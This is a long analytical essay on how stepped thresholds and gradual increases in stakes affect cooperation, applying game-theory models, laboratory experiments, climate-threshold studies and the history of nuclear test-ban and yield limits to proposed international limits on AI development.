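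People often cooperate in experiments even when they know the game will end. In 1982, the economist David Kreps and three colleagues proposed that uncertainty about the other player could explain this. If there is some chance that the opponent repays cooperation in kind, even a selfish player may do well to cooperate until near the end. This may delay the breakdown of cooperation without preventing it when the stakes are highest. In a 2006 experiment, pairs of players chose whether to cooperate or cheat in each of two rounds, and the experimenters varied how they split a fixed total stake between the rounds. According to a summary in *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), starting with the smaller stake worked best, but cooperation was low in the high-stakes round.

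### Testing an unknown partner

The example treats each party's gains and losses as known. In practice, a government may not know whether a rival intends to comply for as long as compliance benefits it or to cheat when it would gain the most. The economist Joel Watson has studied how partners can start small to find out. A summary of his research grant, listed in the database Grantome, gives arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples. Countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly, because a country that complied while the other cheated would face disaster. They usually proceed in phases, and a partner with no interest in long-term cooperation may then cheat early, when cheating can do less harm.

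*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who set the stakes of their relationship together, but each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray, without knowing the other's motives. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, shows that partners who are both willing to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they are about each other at the start, provided the stakes rise at a suitable pace. The result is encouraging for AI rivals, who begin with little trust, though it shows only that cooperation is possible.

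If the stakes rise quickly, a dishonest partner does better to behave well for a while and cheat later. With Hua and Watson's model, one can calculate how slowly the stakes must rise to prevent this. Suppose that full trust pays the employee 1 per period and that the discount factor is 0.9. An employee who could gain up to 10 from betrayal at full trust can cooperate indefinitely, and one who could gain more will cheat at some point. Someone who could gain 20 will cheat now instead of waiting only if trust rises by no more than about 5.6 per cent per period. At that rate, it takes about 43 periods to go from a tenth of full trust to full trust. Cheats with less to gain take longer to expose. For someone who could gain 11, the limit is about 1 per cent, and the same increase takes about 229 periods.

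The result limits what a record of compliance can prove. If a developer respects three low thresholds on AI capability while approaching one that is far more valuable to cross, it may be honest or it may be waiting to cross that one. Other parties find it hardest to tell which is true when capability is rising fast, which is also when they most need to know.

A fixed schedule may help. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the arrangements that serve the partners best make honest and dishonest types separate quickly, unlike in Watson's results for partners who can renegotiate as they go. A plausible reason is that partners who have seen some good behaviour want to raise the stakes sooner, and a cheat who expects this has more reason to wait. For AI limits, this is a reason not to let the parties speed up the schedule whenever the early steps go well, though it has to be weighed against the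 need to revise thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. Hua and Watson describe an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) in which players formed partnerships with no fixed end and varied in how much they could entrust to each other. When players knew little about each other's motives, those who could start small and raise the stakes gradually did so, and they built trust.

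### Making the first move without an agreement

Instalments and rising stakes don't explain why a hostile government would take the first step. Schelling noted that proposing a deal can make a party look overeager and weaken its position. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a way to begin without a deal. He described it as an arms race in reverse and named it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT.

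Under GRIT, one side announces a small conciliatory move and carries it out without waiting for a promise in return. According to Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, the next move is larger if the other side reciprocates, and success eventually leads to a general relaxation of tension. Osgood wanted the moves to vary in kind and the risk of each to depend on how far the opponent had reciprocated. The side that goes first therefore risks little at the start and takes larger risks only after it has seen some response.

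In one laboratory test, 96 people played a repeated game against a simulated opponent. In the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the next block, it either carried on as before or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation when the player did not cooperate. In the last block, it always cooperated. The results supported the experimenters' prediction that players who had met the conciliatory strategy would cooperate more from the second block onwards, even when they moved second and could easily exploit the opponent.

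The last block is the most informative because the opponent then behaved identically towards everyone and only its earlier behaviour differed. But the conciliatory strategy combined announcements, cooperation and retaliation, so the test can't show which of these mattered. The simulated opponent also had no domestic critics and nothing to lose if players exploited it. For an AI company, a GRIT move might be to announce a short delay in training and invite its competitors to match it. The company could take this risk only if a competitor that refused would gain little during the delay.

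### Gradual and sudden increases in stakes

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of step size more directly. In 2010, they brought 256 people, mostly students, into a laboratory at Renmin University in Beijing and divided them into 64 groups of four. In each period, every player received 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed stake into a group project. If all four contributed, each got the stake back plus a bonus of the same size. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

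Players could not communicate, and after each period they learned only whether all four had contributed. They knew the current stake but not later stakes or the number of periods. The high stake was 14 points in 16 of the 18 sessions and 12 points in the other two. All groups faced it from period 7 onwards, but their stakes in the first six periods differed.

| Route to the high stake | Stakes in periods 1–6 | Successful groups in period 7 | Successful groups in period 12 |
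|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual increase | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Sudden jump | 2 in every period | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| High from the start | 14 in every period | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Over the last six periods, the gradual groups did better than the groups that faced the high stake from the start (p < 0.01). Their advantage over the groups with a sudden jump was less certain (p = 0.06), and there was no significant difference between the sudden-jump groups and those with a high stake throughout. Another ten groups faced the high stake from the start but received a larger payment for taking part. Only three of them succeeded in period 7, which suggests that the gradual groups did not succeed merely because they had already earned more.

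Whatever the stake, a player gained that amount if the other three contributed and lost it if they did not. For anyone indifferent to risk, contributing therefore made sense at every level if the chance that all three would contribute was at least one half. Yet in the first period, more than 90 per cent of players contributed at the low stake and only about 60 per cent at the high one. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that people expect others to risk 2 points more readily than 14, and that each success makes them more confident about a slightly larger stake. In a small follow-up with 24 people, players' decisions tracked their stated beliefs about the rest of the group.

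One refusal was enough to make a project fail, so small changes in confidence had large effects. If players decide independently, about 66 per cent of groups succeed when the contribution rate is 90 per cent, but only 13 per cent succeed when it is 60 per cent. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, contributions fell by about 15 percentage points and success fell by about 40. After a failure, fewer than 20 per cent of groups succeeded in the next period, and often none did. This fits Schelling's warning that a failed first attempt could ruin the chance of any limit, and it suggests that the first AI threshold should be one that every major developer will almost certainly respect.

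The trust was also specific to the group. After period 12, the experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups playing at the high stake. Players from the gradual groups were at first more likely to contribute than the others (86 per cent against 74 per cent), but the difference vanished after one period. An AI agreement could have the same problem whenever a new company reaches the frontier, because the newcomer has no shared history with the others.

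Gradual change does not always work better. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen (2013) on subsidies for contributions to a public good. When cooperation had already failed and the final subsidy was substantial, a sudden increase in the subsidy revived cooperation more effectively than a gradual one. The subsidies lowered the cost of cooperating, while the Beijing experiment raised the stakes, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that small steps help people extend trust they already have, and that a group that has lost trust may need a larger change.

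### When the gains accumulate

In the Beijing experiment, a player who expected the other three to contribute always earned more by contributing too, so projects failed because players doubted one another. An AI developer, however, may be most tempted to break a limit when it is sure its rivals will comply, since its lead will then be greatest. The experiment is therefore evidence about races that all parties want to leave but continue out of fear. Some AI developers may be in that position, but the experiment provides little evidence about a developer that wants to win.

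The players also started each period afresh, with another 20 points and no extra power from what they had done before. Ye and colleagues point out that contributions in their game could not accumulate. An AI developer, by contrast, can use the system it built by passing one threshold to prepare the next advance. Watson's models include a real temptation to cheat, but there too a player who cheats gains only once, and the relationship then ends.

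Accumulation can change both sides of the inequality. In the example with two thresholds, suppose a party crosses the first and the others don't respond. It has gained 50, and its lead makes it less dependent on them, so it would now lose 45 instead of 90 if they stopped cooperating. Crossing the second threshold would gain it another 50. The second threshold would have held if the party had stopped at the first, but now it fails because 50 is more than 45, even though nobody has moved the threshold or reduced the threatened response.

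## How extra thresholds can weaken one another

A party that crosses the first of several thresholds may meet no response because the step looks too small to be worth a fight. It can then take more steps of the same size until it has gained a large advantage, a strategy called salami tactics. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by inducing them to slice away more and more of their own party.

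Dividing a bargain into instalments limits what each side can lose to a cheat, but it also lets the cheat take smaller gains at less risk. Extra thresholds may also make the parties less sure which line the others expect to hold and where it lies.

### Wading in by degrees

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggested that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts both feet in. If the parents accept that, the child stands up, then walks about at the same depth, then drifts a little deeper. Soon the parents are asking only that the child stay in sight. They never chose to drop the rule, but no single move seemed different enough from the last to make them enforce it.

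Governments face the same difficulty because they cannot define most commitments in full detail. No government would go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers strayed over its border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A rival can probe for it by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If the rival meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident. If nobody objects, it carries on and has a precedent for a slightly larger trespass.

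A developer could probe an AI limit in much the same way, by training a system slightly above the permitted level and blaming a measurement error. Clear red lines are also harder to draw because AI progress is uneven across tasks, as a commenter points out in *Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong.

Failing to enforce one limit can also weaken the others. Schelling argued that a government that escapes one commitment discredits the rest. He quoted the Volciani, a people in Spain whom Roman envoys asked for an alliance after Rome had failed to defend the town of Saguntum against Hannibal. They told the Romans to look for allies somewhere that had never heard of Saguntum. A series of AI thresholds would carry this risk because the same governments and companies would have to defend all of them. A rival could test their resolve at the lowest threshold, where a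 mistake would do it little harm, before deciding whether to try a higher one. The defenders could also use the lowest threshold to show their resolve, but only if they were willing to accept the losses that responding there would bring.

The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time before 1962, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He also thought the Korean War might have begun as an incident that its planners hoped the United States would let pass.

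### Weak points in red lines

The political scientist Dan Altman has studied which limits invite this treatment. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), he describes a crisis as a contest between a government that sets red lines and a challenger that looks for ways around them. The challenger usually relies on the fait accompli, taking a limited gain and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight over it. The American research firm NSI (2018) notes in slides that a fait accompli, unlike coercion, requires no credible threat, although credibility helps the challenger keep what it has taken.

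Altman identifies four weaknesses in red lines that challengers exploit. A line may be arbitrary, with nothing to set it apart from others nearby, or imprecise, so the parties can dispute where it runs. It may also be incomplete, which leaves a way around it, or unverifiable, which lets the offender deny having crossed it. A limit on the computation used to train AI systems could have all four. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers might argue about which computation counted. They could also improve a system by methods the limit did not cover, and outsiders might be unable to check compliance.

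Altman collected data on seizures of territory to test the theory. *By fait accompli, not coercion*, a later research note, counts 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a rival into giving it up. The 2015 study found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries.

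The two-thirds figure does not show how likely a challenger is to attack a grey area compared with a clear border. States may also seize disputed places because they believe they own them, and that belief may also keep the border unclear. Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the description reproduced in Zeringue (2026), small seizures have become the main form of conquest since 1945, and miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since then. So although a small step is less likely to look like a declaration of war, it is not reliably safe.

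The territorial data show that the quality of a line matters, but they do not show the effect of adding more lines. The number of lines can affect their quality indirectly, because negotiators have to define and verify every threshold they add, and a government that defends several must be ready to respond at each. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) warned that an adversary can ignore a public red line, though it did not recommend abandoning red lines. Moving the line does not remove the problem. Altman and Miller examine the limits that governments set on other countries' nuclear programmes, such as a ban on enriching uranium or on testing a weapon, and ask which weaknesses in each limit a determined state can exploit.

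### How many thresholds the injured side will defend

In the earlier example, a full breach gains the offender *G* = 100 and the response costs it *L* = 90, so restraint requires at least two thresholds. That calculation took the response for granted. Suppose now that a full breach harms the other side by *H* = 100 and that responding costs it *C* = 40. If the harm is the same at each of *n* thresholds and the injured side judges each breach separately, it responds only if

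*H*/*n* ≥ *C*.

With two thresholds, each breach does harm of 50, which justifies a cost of 40. With three, each does harm of 33, and the injured side lets it pass. The offender can then take all three steps and collect the full 100 without paying any penalty. A workable number of thresholds must therefore satisfy

*G*/*L* ≤ *n* ≤ *H*/*C*.

In the example, *n* must lie between 1.1 and 2.5, so the only number of thresholds that works is two. The result depends heavily on how much the responder loses by responding.

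| Cost of responding (*C*) | Most thresholds the injured side will defend | Numbers of thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 to 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 1 | None |

At a cost of 60, the injured side would respond to a breach of a single threshold, but the penalty would be too small to deter the breach. With two thresholds, the penalty would be large enough, but the injured side would no longer find it worth imposing.

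An injured side that looks ahead will also count the harm from later steps. Suppose that a response makes up for the harm of the current step and prevents any further steps, and that both sides know all the numbers. If there are two thresholds and the injured side loses 60 by responding, it would not defend the second, since it would lose 60 to avoid a harm of 50. Letting the first breach pass would therefore mean losing the whole 100, so the injured side responds to it. The offender expects this and holds back after all. However, the second threshold is then useless as a fallback, because nobody will defend it if a party gets past the first by accident or misjudgement.

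Looking ahead does not always protect the first threshold. Suppose there are three thresholds, and responding to a breach would do the injured side harm of 40. It would let the third breach pass, because that breach does harm of only 33. It would respond to the second, because letting that pass would also lead to the third, for a total harm of 67. Since the offender therefore won't cross the second threshold, responding to the first breach would save only 33, and the injured side lets it pass. The offender crosses the first threshold and stops. Under these assumptions, an injured side that looks ahead always loses less than it would by responding once, however many thresholds there are.

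These assumptions may not hold. One of the conditions that make salami tactics attractive, according to Maass, is that the challenger can calm fears of future predation. An injured side that believes the first step is also the last will compare 33 with 40 and do nothing. Foresight may also fail to stop gradual gains that shift the balance of power, as a growing lead in AI could. In a model by Fearon, one state repeatedly chooses how to divide a territory, and the other must accept the division or go to war. The territory each state holds determines its chances in a later war. Both states look ahead correctly, yet the outcome still resembles salami tactics.

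Another reply is to match the response to the size of the breach. If responding to one of *n* steps harms the injured side by only 40/*n*, responding is always worthwhile, because the step itself harms it by 100/*n*. But a penalty that shrinks in the same proportion deters no better than a single line, as in the earlier example.

The modest penalty of 12 from the example with ten thresholds would still deter. If the responder's own loss is proportional to the penalty, imposing it means a loss of about 5 and prevents a harm of 10. Schelling describes a real case in which a response was both easy to impose and powerful. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and threatened to resist removal. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, and the French withdrew without a shot being fired.

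However, part of the cost may be as high for a small breach as for a large one, because governments still have to detect the breach, prove it and persuade their allies to act. If this work adds a fixed 10 to the cost of every response, the example allows between two and five thresholds. With six, even the smallest penalty that deters would cost slightly more than the harm it prevents.

Schelling suggested a reputation for occasionally reacting when there was no need to, like a booby trap placed at random. With ten thresholds, a one-in-nine chance of the full penalty of 90 cancels the gain of 10 from each breach. The injured side then loses an average of about 4.4 per breach by responding, which is less than the harm of 10. But each time it does respond, it loses 40 over a harm of 10, so it will be tempted to let that breach go as well. Random punishment would also be hard to write into an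 agreement, because members would expect equal treatment for equal breaches.

### Several targets and no obvious one

Even if every threshold is worth defending, the parties may not know which ones the others take seriously. If two parties each choose at random among *k* equally prominent thresholds, they choose the same one with probability 1/*k*. They always agree when there is one threshold, half the time when there are two, and a quarter of the time when there are four. With three parties and four thresholds, the probability that all three choose the same one is 1/16.

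*Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014) tested a similar problem at the University of Bologna. The main experiment had 240 participants in groups of four, who played twelve periods with the same partners. In each period, every player received 55 tokens and chose how many to keep, at two points each, and how many to put into a group account. If the account received at least 132 of the group's 220 tokens, each member earned one point for every token in it, plus a bonus. If it fell short, the contributors lost the tokens they had put in.

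Some groups had one account with a bonus of 30 points. Others had four accounts, each with the same target of 132 tokens, but only enough tokens to fill one.

| Accounts on offer | Groups that reached a target in period 1 | Success rate over all periods | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 of 12 | 81% | 37.4 tokens |
| Four, one with a higher bonus than the rest | 9 of 12 | 81% | 36.2 tokens |
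| Four identical, one suggested at random by the computer | 7 of 12 | 63% | 30.2 tokens |
| Four identical | 0 of 12 | 48% | 28.3 tokens |
| Four, one with a lower bonus than the rest | 0 of 12 | 38% | 27.2 tokens |

With four identical accounts, at least three players had to choose the same one to reach a threshold, because two players together held only 110 tokens. No group managed this in the first period, and players earned an average of 58 points instead of the 110 they would have earned by contributing nothing. Many groups found a common account later, and in the last four periods the gap from the single-account groups was no longer statistically significant. AI developers may have fewer chances to learn from failed attempts than these players did.

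The problem disappeared when one account offered a higher bonus than the other three. When the computer suggested an account at random, results fell between those for a single account and those for four identical ones, and the overall success rate did not differ significantly from either. When the distinctive account offered a lower bonus, players mostly ignored it and tried to coordinate on one of the three better accounts, which they could not tell apart by value. They earned an average of 130 points per period, compared with 189 in groups that had only one account, even though that account was no better than the one they ignored. For AI limits, this suggests that the most conspicuous threshold should also be the one the parties most want to preserve.

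Two more experiments are relevant to who chooses that threshold. *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, by Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, found that groups tended to settle on the target their wealthiest member preferred. A leading AI developer might have a similar influence. Corazzini and Reggiani let players give their tokens to an intermediary that chose where to spend them. This helped only when the intermediary had formally committed to projects that benefited the group; otherwise it made coordination worse.

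The Bologna team also ran a version closer to splitting one large target into four smaller ones, giving each player 220 tokens so that a group had enough to fill all four accounts. Groups reached at least one target in 77 per cent of periods, about as often as single-account groups reached theirs, but reached all four in only 24 per cent. A series of thresholds may therefore work well if one successful limit is enough, but badly if safety depends on all of them.

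Thresholds on a ladder come in order, unlike these accounts, which competed for the same tokens with nothing to order them. A developer whose capability is rising meets the thresholds one after another, so the next one stands out by its position. Dilution is a greater danger when an agreement sets several kinds of limit at once, such as limits on computation, test scores and automated research, because the parties may then disagree about which comes next.

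### Not knowing where the line is

Experiments on climate change have examined what happens when people know that a threshold exists but not where it lies. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost a further sum, normally €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

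When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups did. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine of ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had only a 7 per cent chance. Average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77. Nearly all players who knew the threshold kept their pledges, while 82 per cent of those who didn't know it bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

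Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. Suppose that the others have bought enough for complete safety if one player also keeps a promise. By holding back one expensive chip, that player saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, this raises the risk of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Keeping the promise pays only if

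15/*w* ≥ 0.95,

which means a range no wider than about 15.8 chips. The results, with ten groups for each range, followed the prediction closely.

| Possible location of the threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed as much as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
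| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The figures in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012 and may come from the same games, so the three middle rows are the new evidence. They show cooperation failing over a small change in uncertainty, even though the threshold's average location stayed the same.

This only appears to conflict with Schelling's advice to be unpredictable, because both cases depend on the same comparison. Uncertainty deters a small breach if the extra risk of punishment, multiplied by the size of the punishment, is at least as large as the gain. Schelling's random response can meet this condition if the penalty is severe enough. In the experiment, the penalty was fixed at €15, so a wider range made each broken promise less risky.

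Several thresholds could create the same uncertainty even if negotiators defined each one exactly. A developer might know that its rivals would eventually respond but not at which threshold, so the uncertain range would run from the lowest threshold they might enforce to the highest. In the experiments, the loss also followed automatically once the group fell short. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that nature enforces an agreement when countries know the threshold and avoiding it is valuable enough. Rivals in AI could not rely on that at an arbitrary limit, because crossing it need not have any consequence unless they choose to respond.

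Later information can repair some of the damage. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) split 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40 to spend over ten rounds. Players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group's total contributions missed a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these learned a narrower range halfway through.

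At a threshold of $120, 90 per cent of groups that knew it from the start would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those that never learned more about it. The rate would have been 40 per cent for groups that received a range of $84 to $156 and 70 per cent for those that received $108 to $132. The narrower range significantly raised contributions in the second half, but with ten groups per condition, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

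### Where an intermediate target helped

An experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2011), which Hurlstone and colleagues also discuss, gives the best evidence that extra thresholds do not always do harm. Each of 57 groups of six people had ten rounds to collect €120. Each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. Rich players had €40 to spend and another €60 at stake, while poor players had €20 to spend and another €30 at stake. If a group missed the target, its members had a 90 per cent chance of losing the money at stake.

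About half the groups also had an intermediate target of €60 to reach by the end of round five. If they missed it, each remaining round carried a 20 per cent chance of an event that cost every player a tenth of their money. Groups of rich players always reached the final target, with or without the intermediate one. Among groups with three rich and three poor players, the success rate was about 60 per cent without an intermediate target and two-thirds with one.

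The contrast was clearest among the poor groups. Three of the nine with an intermediate target reached €120, while none of the eight without one did. The task was especially hard for poor groups, because their six players could raise €120 only by spending everything they had available. The number of groups is also small. If the intermediate target had made no difference, all three successes would still have fallen among those nine groups about one time in eight.

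An intermediate target had a stronger effect on the first half of the game, making both poor and mixed groups significantly more likely to collect €60 by round five. In the mixed groups, the rich players gave more when the poor gave less. Contributions fell sharply after round five. They recovered in the rich and mixed groups but stayed low in the poor ones, so groups that met the lower threshold did not reliably meet the final one.

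The intermediate target also avoided the weaknesses that make extra thresholds dangerous. Everyone knew exactly where it was, it came before the final target, and money given towards it counted towards both. The computer imposed the loss, so no player had to decide whether a small failure was worth punishing. Responding cost the players nothing, so *C* was zero and the inequality *H*/*n* ≥ *C* no longer limited the number of thresholds. AI rivals could come close to this only if they arranged in advance for a penalty to follow each breach, without a new decision by the side that would bear the burden of imposing it.

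## Stepped limits on nuclear test yields and uranium enrichment

Governments have twice set a series of limits on a quantity that increases continuously. Between 1963 and 1996, they restricted nuclear tests first by location, then by explosive yield, and finally altogether. With Iran, they set limits on uranium enrichment, which can be almost any percentage from under 1 to nearly 100. Neither set of limits carried an automatic penalty, unlike the intermediate target in Milinski's experiment. Governments had to detect each breach themselves and decide whether responding was worthwhile.

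### A ban on places, then a limit on size

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a complete test ban in 1958. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the talks soon stalled over how to verify a ban on underground tests. In 1960, the United States proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75 and doing joint research to help lower that threshold. Because the limit was set in seismic magnitude, the parties would not have had to convert magnitude into explosive yield. The approach lost momentum when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

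Meanwhile, both sides had stopped testing without a treaty. In August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It began the next day, and within 60 days it set off 30 atmospheric explosions whose total power exceeded that of all previous tests. This quick start suggests that preparations had continued during the pause. This is an example of overhang, progress that accumulates unused under a limit and is put to use quickly when the limit breaks down.

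By 1963, the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three, but neither leader proposed five. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and took ten days to agree on a ban in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. This limit marked a difference in kind rather than degree, as Schelling recommended, and each side could use its own instruments to check compliance. The ban has held for decades, and even France and China, which never signed it, moved their tests underground, France after 1974 and China after 1980.

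Compliance was also easy, because weapons designers could keep testing underground. The Federation of American Scientists (1974) counted 477 tests in the 18 years before the treaty, or about 26 a year, and 456 in roughly ten years after it, or about 44 a year. By ending most of the fallout, the treaty also removed much of the public pressure for a full ban. The National Academies found little serious effort towards one for the next 14 years.

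### The objections to 150 kilotons

US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer. A member of the Soviet delegation recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he had expected a single figure of perhaps 100, 200 or 300.

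Seismic stations abroad could monitor any of the three American figures, so verification did not settle the choice. The number mainly reflected how little the US weapons programme was prepared to give up. The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976. Before then, the United States tested prototypes at about two to seven times the permitted yield and collected the data it needed for the MX and Trident II missile warheads. An AI limit with a distant starting date could set off a similar rush.

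Many supporters of a full ban opposed the treaty because it legitimised tests below the limit. US governments had said for years that they wanted to end all testing and that verification was the only obstacle, but the treaty allowed far larger explosions than verification required. FAS argued that the treaty mostly prohibited tests neither side intended to conduct, and that countries considering their own nuclear weapons would see it as a fraud. Senator Edmund Muskie, in a newspaper debate reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban* (1974), pointed out that most tests were already smaller than 100 kilotons.

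FAS also called a threshold "a dead end on the road to a total ban", because the 150-kiloton limit gave no basis for choosing the next one. It thought a total ban would be easier to monitor, since inspectors would only need to know whether an explosion had occurred. Muskie predicted "constant bickering" over the size of tests. Senator James Buckley, who also opposed a full ban, compared the threshold to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which restricted battleships but did not stop the development of aircraft carriers.

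The treaty's supporters expected the parties to lower the threshold as confidence grew, and eventually to eliminate it. The text, reproduced by PNND, committed both countries to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests, but it set no lower thresholds and no dates. Thirty-seven senators had asked for a quota on tests that would shrink to zero, as a fallback if a full ban proved impossible. The original agreement would then have included the later reductions, so the parties would not have had to negotiate each one separately.

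### How an error in measurement led to accusations

Muskie's prediction came true as soon as the limit took effect. Seismologists estimated the yield of a Soviet test from the size of the waves it sent through the Earth, using a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *correction*,

where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. They obtained *A* and *B* from explosions of known size, mainly in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock, which transmits the waves strongly. A Soviet test therefore produced larger waves than a Nevada test of the same yield, and without the right correction it looked too big. The United States had reason to expect this. In 1965, it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300.

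In 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel agreed that the yield estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. According to van der Vink and Paine, this half-correction led the US government to accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout most of the 1980s.

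The yield estimates were also subject to random error. Officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only a one-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less, although some officials told Congress that the Soviet Union could test at that yield and appear compliant. If the errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 200-kiloton test had about a one-in-five chance, and the chance that five such tests would all pass was below one in 2,000. Random error therefore did little to help a persistent cheat, but it could easily make an honest party look guilty, because half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure above the limit.

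The US Congress asked its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the dispute. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts applied the same methods to them. All the estimates fell within the range expected of tests at or below the limit, and the study concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. It judged that combining several types of seismic wave and calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3.

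The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that the change hid real violations of around 300 kilotons. The Alaskan test counts against this, because it revealed the problem nine years before the treaty existed. Later evidence also favoured the seismologists. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded four of them well enough to compare, and for those four the published yields matched the seismic estimates to within a factor of 1.3. However, four tests are a small sample, and the two main accounts of the dispute are not independent, since van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment study.

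President Reagan's administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole beside the bomb to measure how fast the shock wave spreads. Soviet scientists watched a demonstration in Nevada in 1988. According to press accounts cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet news agency reported a seismic estimate of 140 kilotons. The US government maintained that the test had complied. Both governments accepted an ambiguous result when neither wanted a quarrel, which suggests that measurement error alone did not cause the earlier accusations.

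### Whether the partial limits led to the full ban

The 150-kiloton limit held from 1976 until testing stopped, with no confirmed violation, even though it went unratified for the first 14 years. Each side's restraint gave the other a reason to continue, but neither had much to gain from cheating, so *G* in the earlier inequality was small. Both had probably tested their next generation of large weapons before the deadline, and more accurate missiles reduced the need for high yields. The United States also had its own reasons to avoid very large explosions, which had damaged buildings in Las Vegas. Between 1976 and ratification in 1990, the two countries still carried out about 500 tests below the limit.

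The threshold did not prevent negotiations on a full ban. The Carter administration set the 1974 treaty aside and began new talks in 1977, which produced most of a draft text. The National Academies attribute their failure to opposition from the weapons laboratories, the priority given to another arms treaty, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The threshold did more to delay a full ban in the 1980s, when the Reagan and Bush administrations insisted on ratifying the 1974 treaty before considering anything stricter. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a total ban, so working on it took time away from a treaty they opposed.

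One benefit of the dispute was that both countries accepted foreign inspectors and equipment at their test sites, which made intrusive verification more familiar. But the threshold was only partly responsible for this, since private and academic agreements also brought American seismic stations to the Soviet Union, starting in 1986.

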